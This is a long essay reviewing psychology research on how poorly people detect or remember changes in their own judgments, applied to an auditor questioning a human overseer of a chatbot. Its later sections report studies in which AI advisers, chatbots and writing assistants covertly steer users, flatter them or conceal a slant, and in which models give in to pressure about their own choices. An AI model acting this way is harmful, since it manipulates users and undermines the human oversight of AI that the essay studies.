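If people hold a verdict because of the reason they give, refuting that reason should weaken the verdict. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tested this in *Moral Dumbfounding*, a manuscript from 2000. They told students about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. The two use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a child with birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt took this as evidence for his intuition-first theory of moral judgment.

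Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged that conclusion in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people didn't believe the story's claim that the episode would do no harm. The interviewer had told these people to drop their objection about harm without answering it. Others thought that sex between siblings breaks a moral rule whether or not it hurts anybody, which is a reason even if the interviewer doesn't accept it. Once the researchers accounted for both kinds of reason, very few people seemed truly dumbfounded. The commentary on Newell and Shanks adds that we shouldn't draw conclusions about ordinary moral reasoning from how people defend their verdicts on such unusual cases.

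An auditor could easily make the interviewer's mistake. Suppose the overseer says she failed a chatbot's answer about painkillers because the user might have been drinking. The auditor tells her to assume the user was sober, and she still fails it. This could mean the drinking was never her real reason. But she may have read enough of these conversations to doubt what users say about their drinking, in which case the assumption hasn't removed her reason. Or she may have another reason that is enough on its own, such as a belief that the chatbot shouldn't discuss doses with anyone. The auditor should ask whether she accepts the assumption and what else would have to change for her to pass the answer.

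## Can people tell that their view has changed and what it was before?

When an auditor asks the overseer why her verdict changed, she may not realize that her view has changed, or she may misremember what she thought in March. If she believes she has always read the medical rule loosely, she will deny that her view changed and say the March verdict was a slip. If she remembers reading the rule as a ban on any mention of doses, when in March she only thought the figure was too high, she will explain a change from a strict reading to a lenient one that never happened.

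### Remembering an earlier belief

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) tested how well people remember a belief after changing it. They asked students about spanking, a topic on which most students have an opinion but few know the research. At the start of a semester, as part of a longer survey, students rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). The researchers then invited students with clear views, meaning ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9.

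Seven to eleven weeks later, the 128 participants read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for only one side. Half of them read the side they already agreed with. After a break and some tests on the text, they rated the claim again. The experimenter then took that sheet away and asked them to circle, on a new one, the answer they had given at the start of the semester. A second experiment with 117 students followed much the same plan.

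The table gives the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams flipped the scale for students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a strong view and 5 means unsure.

| | Belief at the start | Belief after reading | Remembered starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
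| Second experiment, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved by 1.8 points on average, but by only 0.4 according to their own memory. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

Some of this movement probably had nothing to do with the text. People selected for extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the next time, because some of them first picked a more extreme number than they usually would. Even students who read a text they agreed with drifted 0.3 to 0.4 points towards the middle. If we subtract that drift, the opposing text moved students' beliefs by about 1.4 points and their memories of the starting belief by about 0.9, still roughly two thirds as far.

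Students who understood or remembered the text better were no better at remembering what they had believed before reading it. The researchers warn against making too much of a null result, but it gives an auditor no reason to expect the most careful readers to remember their earlier views best. Stating their present belief just before trying to remember the old one also didn't seem to affect students' answers. Wolfe and Williams report that later reversing the order of the two questions made no difference.

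The researchers discuss several possible explanations. The students may have had little to remember, since some of them perhaps made up their first rating on the spot. The text was also fresh in their minds, so whatever it had led them to believe came to mind first. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed a third explanation in 1989, that people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their present one and asking whether it is likely to have changed. On most subjects they assume it hasn't.

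On Ross's account, people who expect to have changed could make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much they changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) cites research in which people exaggerated how much their personalities had improved. An overseer who has just finished a training course might likewise remember her old grading as cruder than it was.

### Denying that anything changed

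Psychologists had found the same bias in attitudes decades earlier. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell reported in 1970 that people whose attitudes had shifted tended to remember the old attitude as close to the new one. In a study published in 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students what they thought about bussing children to schools in other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration, then put them into small discussion groups with others who agreed with them. One member of each group was working for the researchers and argued hard for the other side. The students moved towards this person's position, and the original view they then remembered was closer to their new view than to the one they had recorded.

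Ordinary forgetting doesn't seem to explain this. Jeremy Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* reports that students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their earlier views correctly, while those who had taken part said it had not significantly changed their minds and, if anything, had confirmed what they already thought. An overseer in their position would sincerely tell the auditor that their view had not changed.

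Showing people their earlier answer should help them tell whether their view has changed, but they may not notice if the answer shown is wrong. In *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?*, Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2020) asked some people to verify a belief about gun control that they had supposedly reported earlier, but which was the opposite of what they had said. In preliminary results, 80% of these people confirmed the false belief as their own. Some of them may have had doubts but trusted the researchers' records, like the silent participants in swap experiments. Verifying a belief had no overall effect on what people believed after they read a text about gun control, whereas the swapped survey answers in the Swedish experiments did shift later opinions.

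### Arguments that move with the verdict

An overseer usually weighs several considerations, and she may misremember how she weighed them as well as what she decided. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied this by having students judge an invented libel case. The software company Quest was suing Jack Smith, a shareholder, over a gloomy message he had posted about it on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed soon after he posted it, and the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which was subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which was not.

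Before hearing about the case, students answered similar questions about other companies and people. They then read the case, chose a verdict and rated the arguments. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from -5 to 5, on which positive numbers favour Quest.

In the main analysis of the first experiment, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the verdict, the two groups' average ratings were fairly close, at 0.37 for the future Quest supporters and -0.20 for the future Smith supporters. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and -1.56, and ratings on all six points had shifted towards the verdict. Both groups at first found the newspaper and telephone comparisons mildly convincing, but each later accepted the one that suited its verdict and rejected the other. Although the case was finely balanced, three quarters of the students gave one of the two highest ratings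 for confidence in their verdict.

Some students also rated the arguments partway through, while they thought they were waiting for another judge's decision in a related case. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they were going to. Holyoak and Simon take this to mean that the shift is part of how people reach a decision, rather than a justification they add afterwards. These students had just said which side they were leaning towards, which weakens the evidence a little, but six of the 30 later changed sides, so the leaning wasn't a firm decision for all of them.

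In another experiment, the researchers changed one part of the story. Some students read that Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism of companies, and others read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% in the second. Smith's history bears most directly on his motive, but it also affected students' ratings of whether his message was true and whether it had caused the collapse.

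A dishonest past is some reason to doubt what a person writes, so these students might just have found Smith less credible. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of both explanations. The ratings better fitted a model in which Smith's history changed students' view of his motive, that view changed their verdict, and the verdict changed their other judgments. Simon et al. (2004) later stressed that the shift had reached inferences with little or no connection to the changed information. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that in further work on a legal case, when people changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match.

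Two of the experiments also tested memory. In one, 18 students tried to recall ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before reading the case. The instructions were not to give the rating they would now think correct. Among students who had decided for Quest, the average recalled rating almost exactly matched the original average. Among those who had decided for Smith, the recalled average was -1.32, while the original was -0.30. With so few students, this gap could have been due to chance.

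The other memory test, with 63 students and a delay of only about half an hour, showed a clear bias. The two groups' original ratings differed by 0.24 points, but the original ratings they remembered differed by 0.97. Their memories blended their old and new ratings, and the new ratings predicted what they recalled slightly better than the old ones did. These errors are small on an 11-point scale, but the delay was also very short.

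Suppose that in March the overseer thought the rule was strict, the user's drinking mattered and the figure on the packet was irrelevant. By the time she passes the answer in September, she may think the rule is looser, the drinking matters less and the figure on the packet is a good argument, and she may remember having thought much of this all along. One of these views may have changed first and led her to change the others. Or the summaries may have moved her towards "acceptable", and she may have reinterpreted the rule as a result. She can give the auditor three reasons that all support her verdict, but this is weak evidence that any particular one of them changed it, since people's reasons tend to shift to fit their verdict whatever caused the change.

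### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Pollsters often ask people directly how something affected their view, without measuring what the view was before. In 2017, several women accused Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct against them when they were underage. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support Moore, and 29% said more likely, which appalled some commentators.

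Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. This is called response substitution, which means answering a different question from the one asked. Someone who loved the service at a restaurant but hated the food may call the service terrible because they want to complain about the food. Similarly, someone asked how their attitude changed may report their current attitude instead.

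Graham and Coppock call the usual question ("did this make you more or less likely to...?") the change format. They propose a counterfactual format instead, which asks people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first. People no longer have to work out two attitudes and compare them in a single step, and they can say what they think now before anyone asks about change.

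One example is Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Few people outside his district would have heard of the accusation. One group of survey respondents read a short profile that included it, then said whether it made them more or less likely to support Cornish against a moderate Democrat. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely. Among Republicans, 57% said it made no difference, and the rest split fairly evenly between more and less likely. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the accusation greatly reduced support for Cornish among Democrats and barely changed it among Republicans.

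Another group answered in the counterfactual format. Some read the profile with the accusation and some without it, and all rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to support Cornish. Each person then imagined having read the other version and gave a second rating. The reported change is the rating with the accusation minus the rating without it. A hypothetical Democrat who would never vote for Cornish and answers 1 both times reports a change of 0, though in the change format she might well have said "less likely". A hypothetical Republican who answers 4 with the accusation and 6 without it reports a change of 4 − 6 = −2.

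Each person read a randomly chosen version first, so the first ratings also form an ordinary experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the accusation's average effect. The table compares the three results.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format, "more likely" minus "less likely" | −85 percentage points | −5 percentage points |
| Counterfactual format, 7-point scale | −0.49 | −1.07 |
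| Experiment, 7-point scale | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The accusation hurt Cornish among Republicans and had no detectable effect among Democrats. Answers in the change format suggested the reverse. Answers in the counterfactual format were off by half a point for Democrats and nearly a point for Republicans, but they correctly indicated which party had moved more. The groups were small (53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question on its own), so the exact sizes of these effects and errors are uncertain.

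To test whether response substitution explained these answers, the researchers asked another group to rate their support for Cornish before answering the change question. The share of Democrats who said "less likely" fell from 87% to 63%, while the share of Republicans who said so rose from 24% to 38%. Fewer people seem to have used the change question to express their opinion of Cornish once they had already stated it. Across nine topics, the share of people who reported any change was about 10 percentage points lower when they rated their present attitude first.

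Graham and Coppock compared both question formats with an experiment on ten topics, separately for each party, which gave 20 comparisons. The change format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format did so in three. In two of those three, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was clearly different from zero. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which corrects the published article, identifies the third as the Cornish result for Democrats, who reported a clear drop that the experiment did not find.

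Direct questions about change may also have misled psychologists. In some experiments, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and afterwards said their attitudes had become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that this polarisation mostly appears when researchers ask people how their attitudes have changed, and tends not to appear when researchers compare ratings from before and after the reading.

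Graham and Coppock stress that even the better format gives only people's beliefs about what affected them. It also requires the questioner to name a possible influence. To ask the overseer how she would have judged the painkiller answer if the summary had mentioned the user's heavy drinking, the auditor must already know that the summary left it out.

The view she would otherwise have held also differs from the view she held in March. Suppose her willingness to pass the answer rose from 20 to 80 on a 100-point scale between March and September, and a colleague's argument would have raised it to 50 without any slanted summaries. Her view changed by 60 points, but a correct answer to the counterfactual question would attribute only 30 of them to the summaries. The auditor needs both figures, and memory is a poor source for either.

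### Trump's conviction

On 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted Donald Trump on 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. The polling company YouGov was partway through interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans, whom it questioned every four weeks. About 38% had already answered when the news came, and the rest answered afterwards. This allowed researchers to compare self-reported change with measured change.

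Among people who had supported Trump in the previous round, support for him was 1.5 percentage points higher in the group that answered after the verdict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when asked about the verdict's effect, 60.5% of these supporters said it had made them much more likely to vote for Trump.

The counterfactual format erred in the other direction. In the round before the verdict, the survey asked people how they would vote if the jury convicted Trump and how they would vote if it did not. About 10% of Trump's supporters said they would stay with him only if the jury did not convict. If they were right, nearly all of them should have left after the verdict. But in the next round, only about 66% of them still supported Trump even before the jury reached its decision, compared with 94% of his other supporters, and the gap was no wider afterwards. Their answers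 seem to have reflected weak support that came and went throughout the campaign, rather than any special sensitivity to a conviction.

Some of the 60.5% may have been telling the truth about their enthusiasm, since a person already certain to vote for Trump can become keener without changing their answer about vote choice. People who expected a conviction might have taken it into account beforehand, though the survey found no drop in support among those who had not expected it. People answering the counterfactual questions were also making a forecast, whereas an auditor asks about something that has already happened. Even so, two reasonable ways of asking the same people gave opposite results, and the recorded votes hardly changed.

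### What a dated record settles

The YouGov panel could show this because people had stated their voting intentions before the verdict. The March file gives the overseer a similar earlier record, provided it matches the logs.

The file shows that her verdict changed, but not how much her view did. A change from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" could mean that her willingness to pass the answer rose from 45 to 55 or from 5 to 95. A numerical rating each time would show which, although a single pair of ratings can differ by chance. If she had rated ten similar answers in March and ten more in September, a consistent rise would be much harder to attribute to chance.

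Any notes she made in March are better evidence of how she read the rule then than anything she says in September. Ideally, they would cover the reasons she rejected as well as those she relied on, since her memory of both may have shifted. But even these notes can leave out what was influencing her.

More dates would narrow the search for a cause. If the overseer failed a similar answer on 20 June, passed another on 5 July and stayed lenient from then on, her view probably changed in those two weeks, and a memo from August can't have been responsible. But if the company circulated a memo on 25 June and updated the assistant on 27 June, the dates would fit both causes, and a confident explanation from her that mentioned only the memo wouldn't show which was responsible.

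## Do people who work with AI know what moved their judgment?

The overseer's assistant may have changed how she reads the rule, so the auditor needs to know how well people can tell when an AI system has influenced them. Several research teams have measured how much AI changed people's judgments and asked them about its influence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead tried the choice blindness trick on people judging AI answers, a task close to the overseer's own work.

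### Raters shown the answer they had rejected

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same question and clicks on the better one. The company uses thousands of these clicks to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. It then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

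Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In half of the rounds, just under a second after the rater clicked, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, this was the answer the rater had just rejected. The page showed neither the other answer nor the labels A and B, so raters could check the displayed answer only against their memory.

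The 50 raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them objected to none. Nine of those 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it at the time and kept quiet, or worked it out later.

One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A rater chose the answer that traced the name to Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as specific and accurate, and said they had chosen it for its claim about brightness.

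To find out where such reasons came from, Wu had several language models compare each one with both answers, then checked the models' coding by hand. Of the 200 reasons, 21% could be traced to the swapped answer. One rater praised a clear list of steps that only the swapped answer contained. Another 34.5% could be traced to the original answer. One of these praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was missing from the answer on the page. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer ("Good response. I like it"), and the remaining 9% were the objections.

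Raters therefore gave reasons drawn from the answer they had chosen more often than reasons drawn from the one they were shown. In this respect they were more like people choosing pension funds than people choosing photographs. Wu treats reasons drawn from the original answer as a sign of implicit detection, but a rater can remember why they chose an answer without noticing that the page shows a different one.

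Working overseers may well detect swaps at a higher rate than 9%. The sample was small, the texts were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the choice. Wu notes that professional rating platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot. The coding was also strict. A rater who called the displayed answer poor, but didn't say it was the wrong one, counted as having missed the swap.

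The raters may also have had little preference to defend. They agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Either many of the pairs were close or many of the raters were careless. The overseer has a rule and some experience of applying it, so she might do better with a page shown a second after her verdict, but she would lose much of that advantage after six months.

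### Would anyone else catch the error?

Wu argues that for training purposes it doesn't matter whether silent raters noticed the swap, since the platform collects only clicks and a rater who says nothing leaves the wrong label in place. This is true once a label is wrong, but choice blindness doesn't make the label wrong, because in the experiment the rater's real choice was already on file when the false page appeared. The finding is that raters are unlikely to catch an error that arose elsewhere.

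Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

Routine quality checks may not catch such an error. Wu trained two reward models, one smaller than the other, on data with some of the labels deliberately reversed. With 10% reversed, the smaller model was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at picking the preferred answer, too small a drop to raise concern. The margin by which preferred answers outscored rejected ones was more sensitive. For the smaller model, it halved once about a sixth of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, once about a third were. Reversing the labels on close pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones.

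Language models used in place of human raters can also accept false claims about what they chose. Wu asked fifteen models to compare 200 pairs and explain their choices, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their earlier messages. When those messages contained only the choice, without the reasoning, four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often and one did so less often. The largest rise was from 1.5% to 51.7%, in DeepSeek-R1, while six models still caught nearly every false claim. Open pressure was much more effective. When Wu told thirteen models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. All fifteen models are well behind the best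 of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Even so, a company that uses a model as a judge would be wise to keep the model's written reasons.

### Three ways to be wrong about an influence

In Wu's experiment with people, the raters' judgments stayed the same and only the record of them was false. The overseer's assistant could have changed her judgment itself, and the overseer could be wrong about this in three ways. She may not notice that the summaries lean towards leniency. She may notice but insist that she made up her own mind. Or she may admit that the summaries affected her but think they changed two of her last 50 verdicts when they changed ten.

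If the auditor asks whether the assistant influenced her, she may say "not really" in all three cases. But if she noticed the slant, she can still describe it, and the auditor can look for it in the summaries. Otherwise, the auditor has to find it without her help.

### Not noticing the slant

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether a slanted writing assistant can change people's opinions. In the first of their two experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant that kept suggesting phrases in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, their views were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. Reading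 the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect.

Most people who had used the slanted assistant called it reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. Some of the same researchers had run a similar experiment a few years earlier, and AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants hadn't noticed the bias then either. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, said that writing with an AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

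About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This makes it hard for an auditor to tell from the logs whether the assistant influenced an overseer. An overseer who never copied a phrase from the assistant would look independent in the logs, and she would probably believe she was.

People can also be poor judges of an adviser that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and some of these also used established persuasion techniques.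 These advisers increased people's preference for the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones.

After the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of people called the two kinds of dishonest adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The gap suggests that a minority sensed something wrong. But asking whether the adviser was helpful gives only a rough idea of how many people noticed the slant, because someone could find a comparison of four fitness trackers useful and still suspect that the adviser had a favourite.

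Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) rely on even less direct evidence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager's promotion of a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the chatbot had lowered the high ratings from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and they had fallen to 6.8 by the second visit. The low ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chatbot's argument and were 4.7 at the second visit.

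The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there on their own. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Their claim that people were unaware of the persuasion has weaker support. They infer it from people finding the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, but a person can like a chatbot and still recognise what it is arguing for.

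An assistant can also seem neutral because it agrees with the user. The Transmitter describes experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which people often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots were only echoing the users' views. Such agreement could keep the overseer from reconsidering a wrong verdict, though it wouldn't explain why her verdict changed.

### Noticing the advice and denying its effect

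The influence was obvious in an early experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each participant then read one of these answers before judging one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

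The analysis covered the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice swayed their judgments in both versions of the dilemma, and in the one with the stranger on the bridge it reversed the majority view. Its influence was about the same whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

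That 80% doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. Suppose 50% of people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60% after advice in favour, and 40% after advice against. If nobody moves against the advice, it has changed ten judgments in every hundred, and the other 90 people are right to say that it made no difference.

Krügel and colleagues got stronger evidence by using each person's own account to work out how that person would have judged the case without advice. Because they had assigned the advice at random, these judgments should have been about the same in both groups if the accounts were accurate. In the example, if the ten people won over by the favourable advice admitted it, the 60% would fall to 50%, and if those won over in the other group did the same, the 40% would rise to 50%.

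In the experiment, however, the judgments people said they would have made without the advice still followed it in all four comparisons (two versions of the problem and two kinds of adviser). In three of the four, the gap between the groups didn't shrink detectably. So the people who said the advice had changed their judgment can't have been mainly those whose judgment it had changed. Nisbett and Wilson found the same mismatch in their experiment with word pairs.

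People's answers removed part of the effect only when the moral adviser had advised them about pushing the stranger. These people seem to have had some idea of how much the advice had influenced them.

The auditor could make the same comparison without deciding whether any particular overseer is right. Suppose half of a team works with lenient summaries and half with strict ones, and everyone then says what they would have decided without a summary. If those answers differ between the two halves as much as the verdicts do, the team isn't correcting for the summaries, even if its members sincerely say they are.

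### Does it help to know about the slant?

The overseer might tell the auditor, "I knew the assistant was a bit soft on these, so I allowed for it." She could be right about the assistant but still not have allowed for it. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,097 people write about topics such as fracking and the death penalty, and compared their opinions with those they had given weeks before. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the writing assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift towards the assistant's position, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

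A warning may change what people say about an AI without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result for chatbots instructed to take the user's side in a personal conflict. An overseer who has read such a label might describe her AI assistant critically to the auditor and still follow its advice.

Other researchers have found that warnings can work. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots argued for positions on 60 British policy issues. Before the conversation, some people saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 percentage points or more. The statistical method pulls the 60 estimates towards one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence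 than it seems. A simpler label had little effect, whereas the card seems to have given people something specific to watch for.

By contrast, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory almost as much when they knew it would try to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, roughly 2 points less than without the disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI lost much of its effect only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

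The two results are compatible if people were responding sensibly. Someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to defend one policy has good reason to suspect that it is leaving out arguments for the others. But a relevant fact is still relevant when the speaker wants to change your mind. If the assistant moved the overseer by pointing out that the dose is printed on every packet, she can know and report that this changed her mind, and her judgment is no worse for it. The problem is harder if the assistant omits that the user drinks heavily, because she can know about the assistant's leanings and still not know the missing fact.

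Timing matters as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice about one type of sample, and people then classified more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the type of sample the AI had got wrong.

| | With the AI's advice | Later, without it |
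|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Had the AI and a warning that it could err | 32% | 15% |

The warning hardly helped people while the AI was advising them, but they repeated its mistake less in their later work. Even so, they made more than twice as many errors as people who had never had the AI. An assistant that the overseer's company switched off in August could still have affected her September verdict.

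An intervention can also protect people without making them more aware. In the experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI tried to manipulate people in conversation. A warning at the right moment made them less likely to go along with the manipulation, but no more likely to flag it or to report afterwards that they had been aware of it. So the auditor can't assume that an overseer who noticed nothing was taken in.

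Across the whole experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to comply and less likely to report any manipulation. The researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected it. But if the pattern holds at work, a company that waits for its overseers to report a slanted assistant will get fewer reports from those who rely heavily on the assistant.

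### Admitting an effect and misjudging its size

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied influence that builds up over hundreds of small judgments, as it might for an overseer. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. After each answer, people saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of sets sad, and could then change their own.

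Participants changed their answer on 33% of the occasions when the AI disagreed. More importantly, their first answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that set. They called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with the AI and 61.4% by the last block of the experiment. First answers did not drift this way when people worked with other people's answers instead.

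A person might well remember changing an answer because the AI disagreed, but there is no comparable event to remember when their first answers drift toward the AI's. An overseer may be able to list the times she read the assistant's suggestion and reversed herself, and sincerely offer that list as a full account of its influence. The list would leave out every case in which she already agreed with the assistant because of what she had learned from it.

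In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people how much they thought AI had influenced them. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working with three programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one was erratic. After working with the biased program, people overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot put these changes on a common scale in two ways, and both times they found that the biased and accurate programs had equal influence. But people said that the accurate one had influenced them more.

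This is some evidence that people underrate a bad influence compared with a good one. It isn't conclusive, because becoming more biased and becoming more accurate are different kinds of change, and comparing their sizes takes some judgment. People may also have understood "influenced" as "willing to follow", in which case they may have answered correctly. An overseer asked about her assistant could interpret the question the same way without saying so. She might gladly credit the assistant with catching details she would have missed, and not think of the slant as influence at all.

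People also tend to think they are harder to influence than others. In the trolley experiment, 80% of the participants said they would have judged the same without advice, but they estimated that only 67% of the other participants would have.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) provides weak evidence of the same trouble with judging size. People in the study talked with chatbots whose opinions moved closer to theirs during the conversation. They noticed the direction of the change but greatly underestimated its size. However, people may be better or worse at judging changes in their own opinions.

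### When the denial is true

Despite this evidence, the largest recent field experiment gives auditors good reason not to disbelieve people simply because they deny being influenced. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally, without saying that this was its purpose. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

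The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert chatbot changed one person's answer in a hundred, and all hundred said it hadn't changed theirs, 99 of them would be right. People who changed their minds after the open conversation would at least know it had happened.

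The covert chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up, whereas the overseer's assistant summarises each case she is about to judge. This makes it more like the slanted writing assistant or the dishonest adviser, which directly addressed the question people went on to answer and influenced them much more. The overseer's opinions about the rule may also matter less than the facts she gets from the summary, since leaving out a fact can change her verdict without changing her opinions.

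How much the auditor should believe her denial therefore depends on how often the assistant changes verdicts. If it changes 30 in a hundred and every overseer always denies its influence, only 70% of the denials are true. The interviews would sound the same if it changed only one in a hundred. The company could estimate the rate by randomly varying the summaries its overseers receive and comparing their verdicts.

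## Does the way of asking improve the answers?

In most swap experiments, people explained a choice while looking at a false record of it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried a much slower interview that began before people saw the record. People detected 80% of the swaps after this interview, compared with 33% with the usual questioning. The reliability of this result matters to an auditor, who can't change what the overseer noticed in March but can choose what to ask her and in what order.

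### The face-down photograph

Thirty management and engineering students chose one face from each of 15 pairs, taking as long as they liked. The experimenters planned three swaps for each student. In two, the student got the wrong photograph face up, as in the original card trick, and had to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. In the third, the student got the photograph face down and could not turn it over until the end of an interview that lasted 17 to 45 minutes.

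The interviewer used the elicitation interview, a method that Pierre Vermersch developed in France. It aims to get people to describe one particular experience instead of their general beliefs about how they do things. The interviewer first asks the student to recall the moment of choosing. The student tries to hear the interviewer's voice again, asking which face they prefer, and to see the two photographs as they looked then. The interviewer watches for signs that the memory has returned, such as slower speech and eyes that drift into empty space.

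The interviewer then asks about what happened, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What happens after this?" Each answer leads to a more detailed question. If the student started with the eyes, the interviewer asks how the student looked at them and whether the rest of the face was also visible. The interviewer also asks about the decision itself: "how did you know that you had made your choice?"

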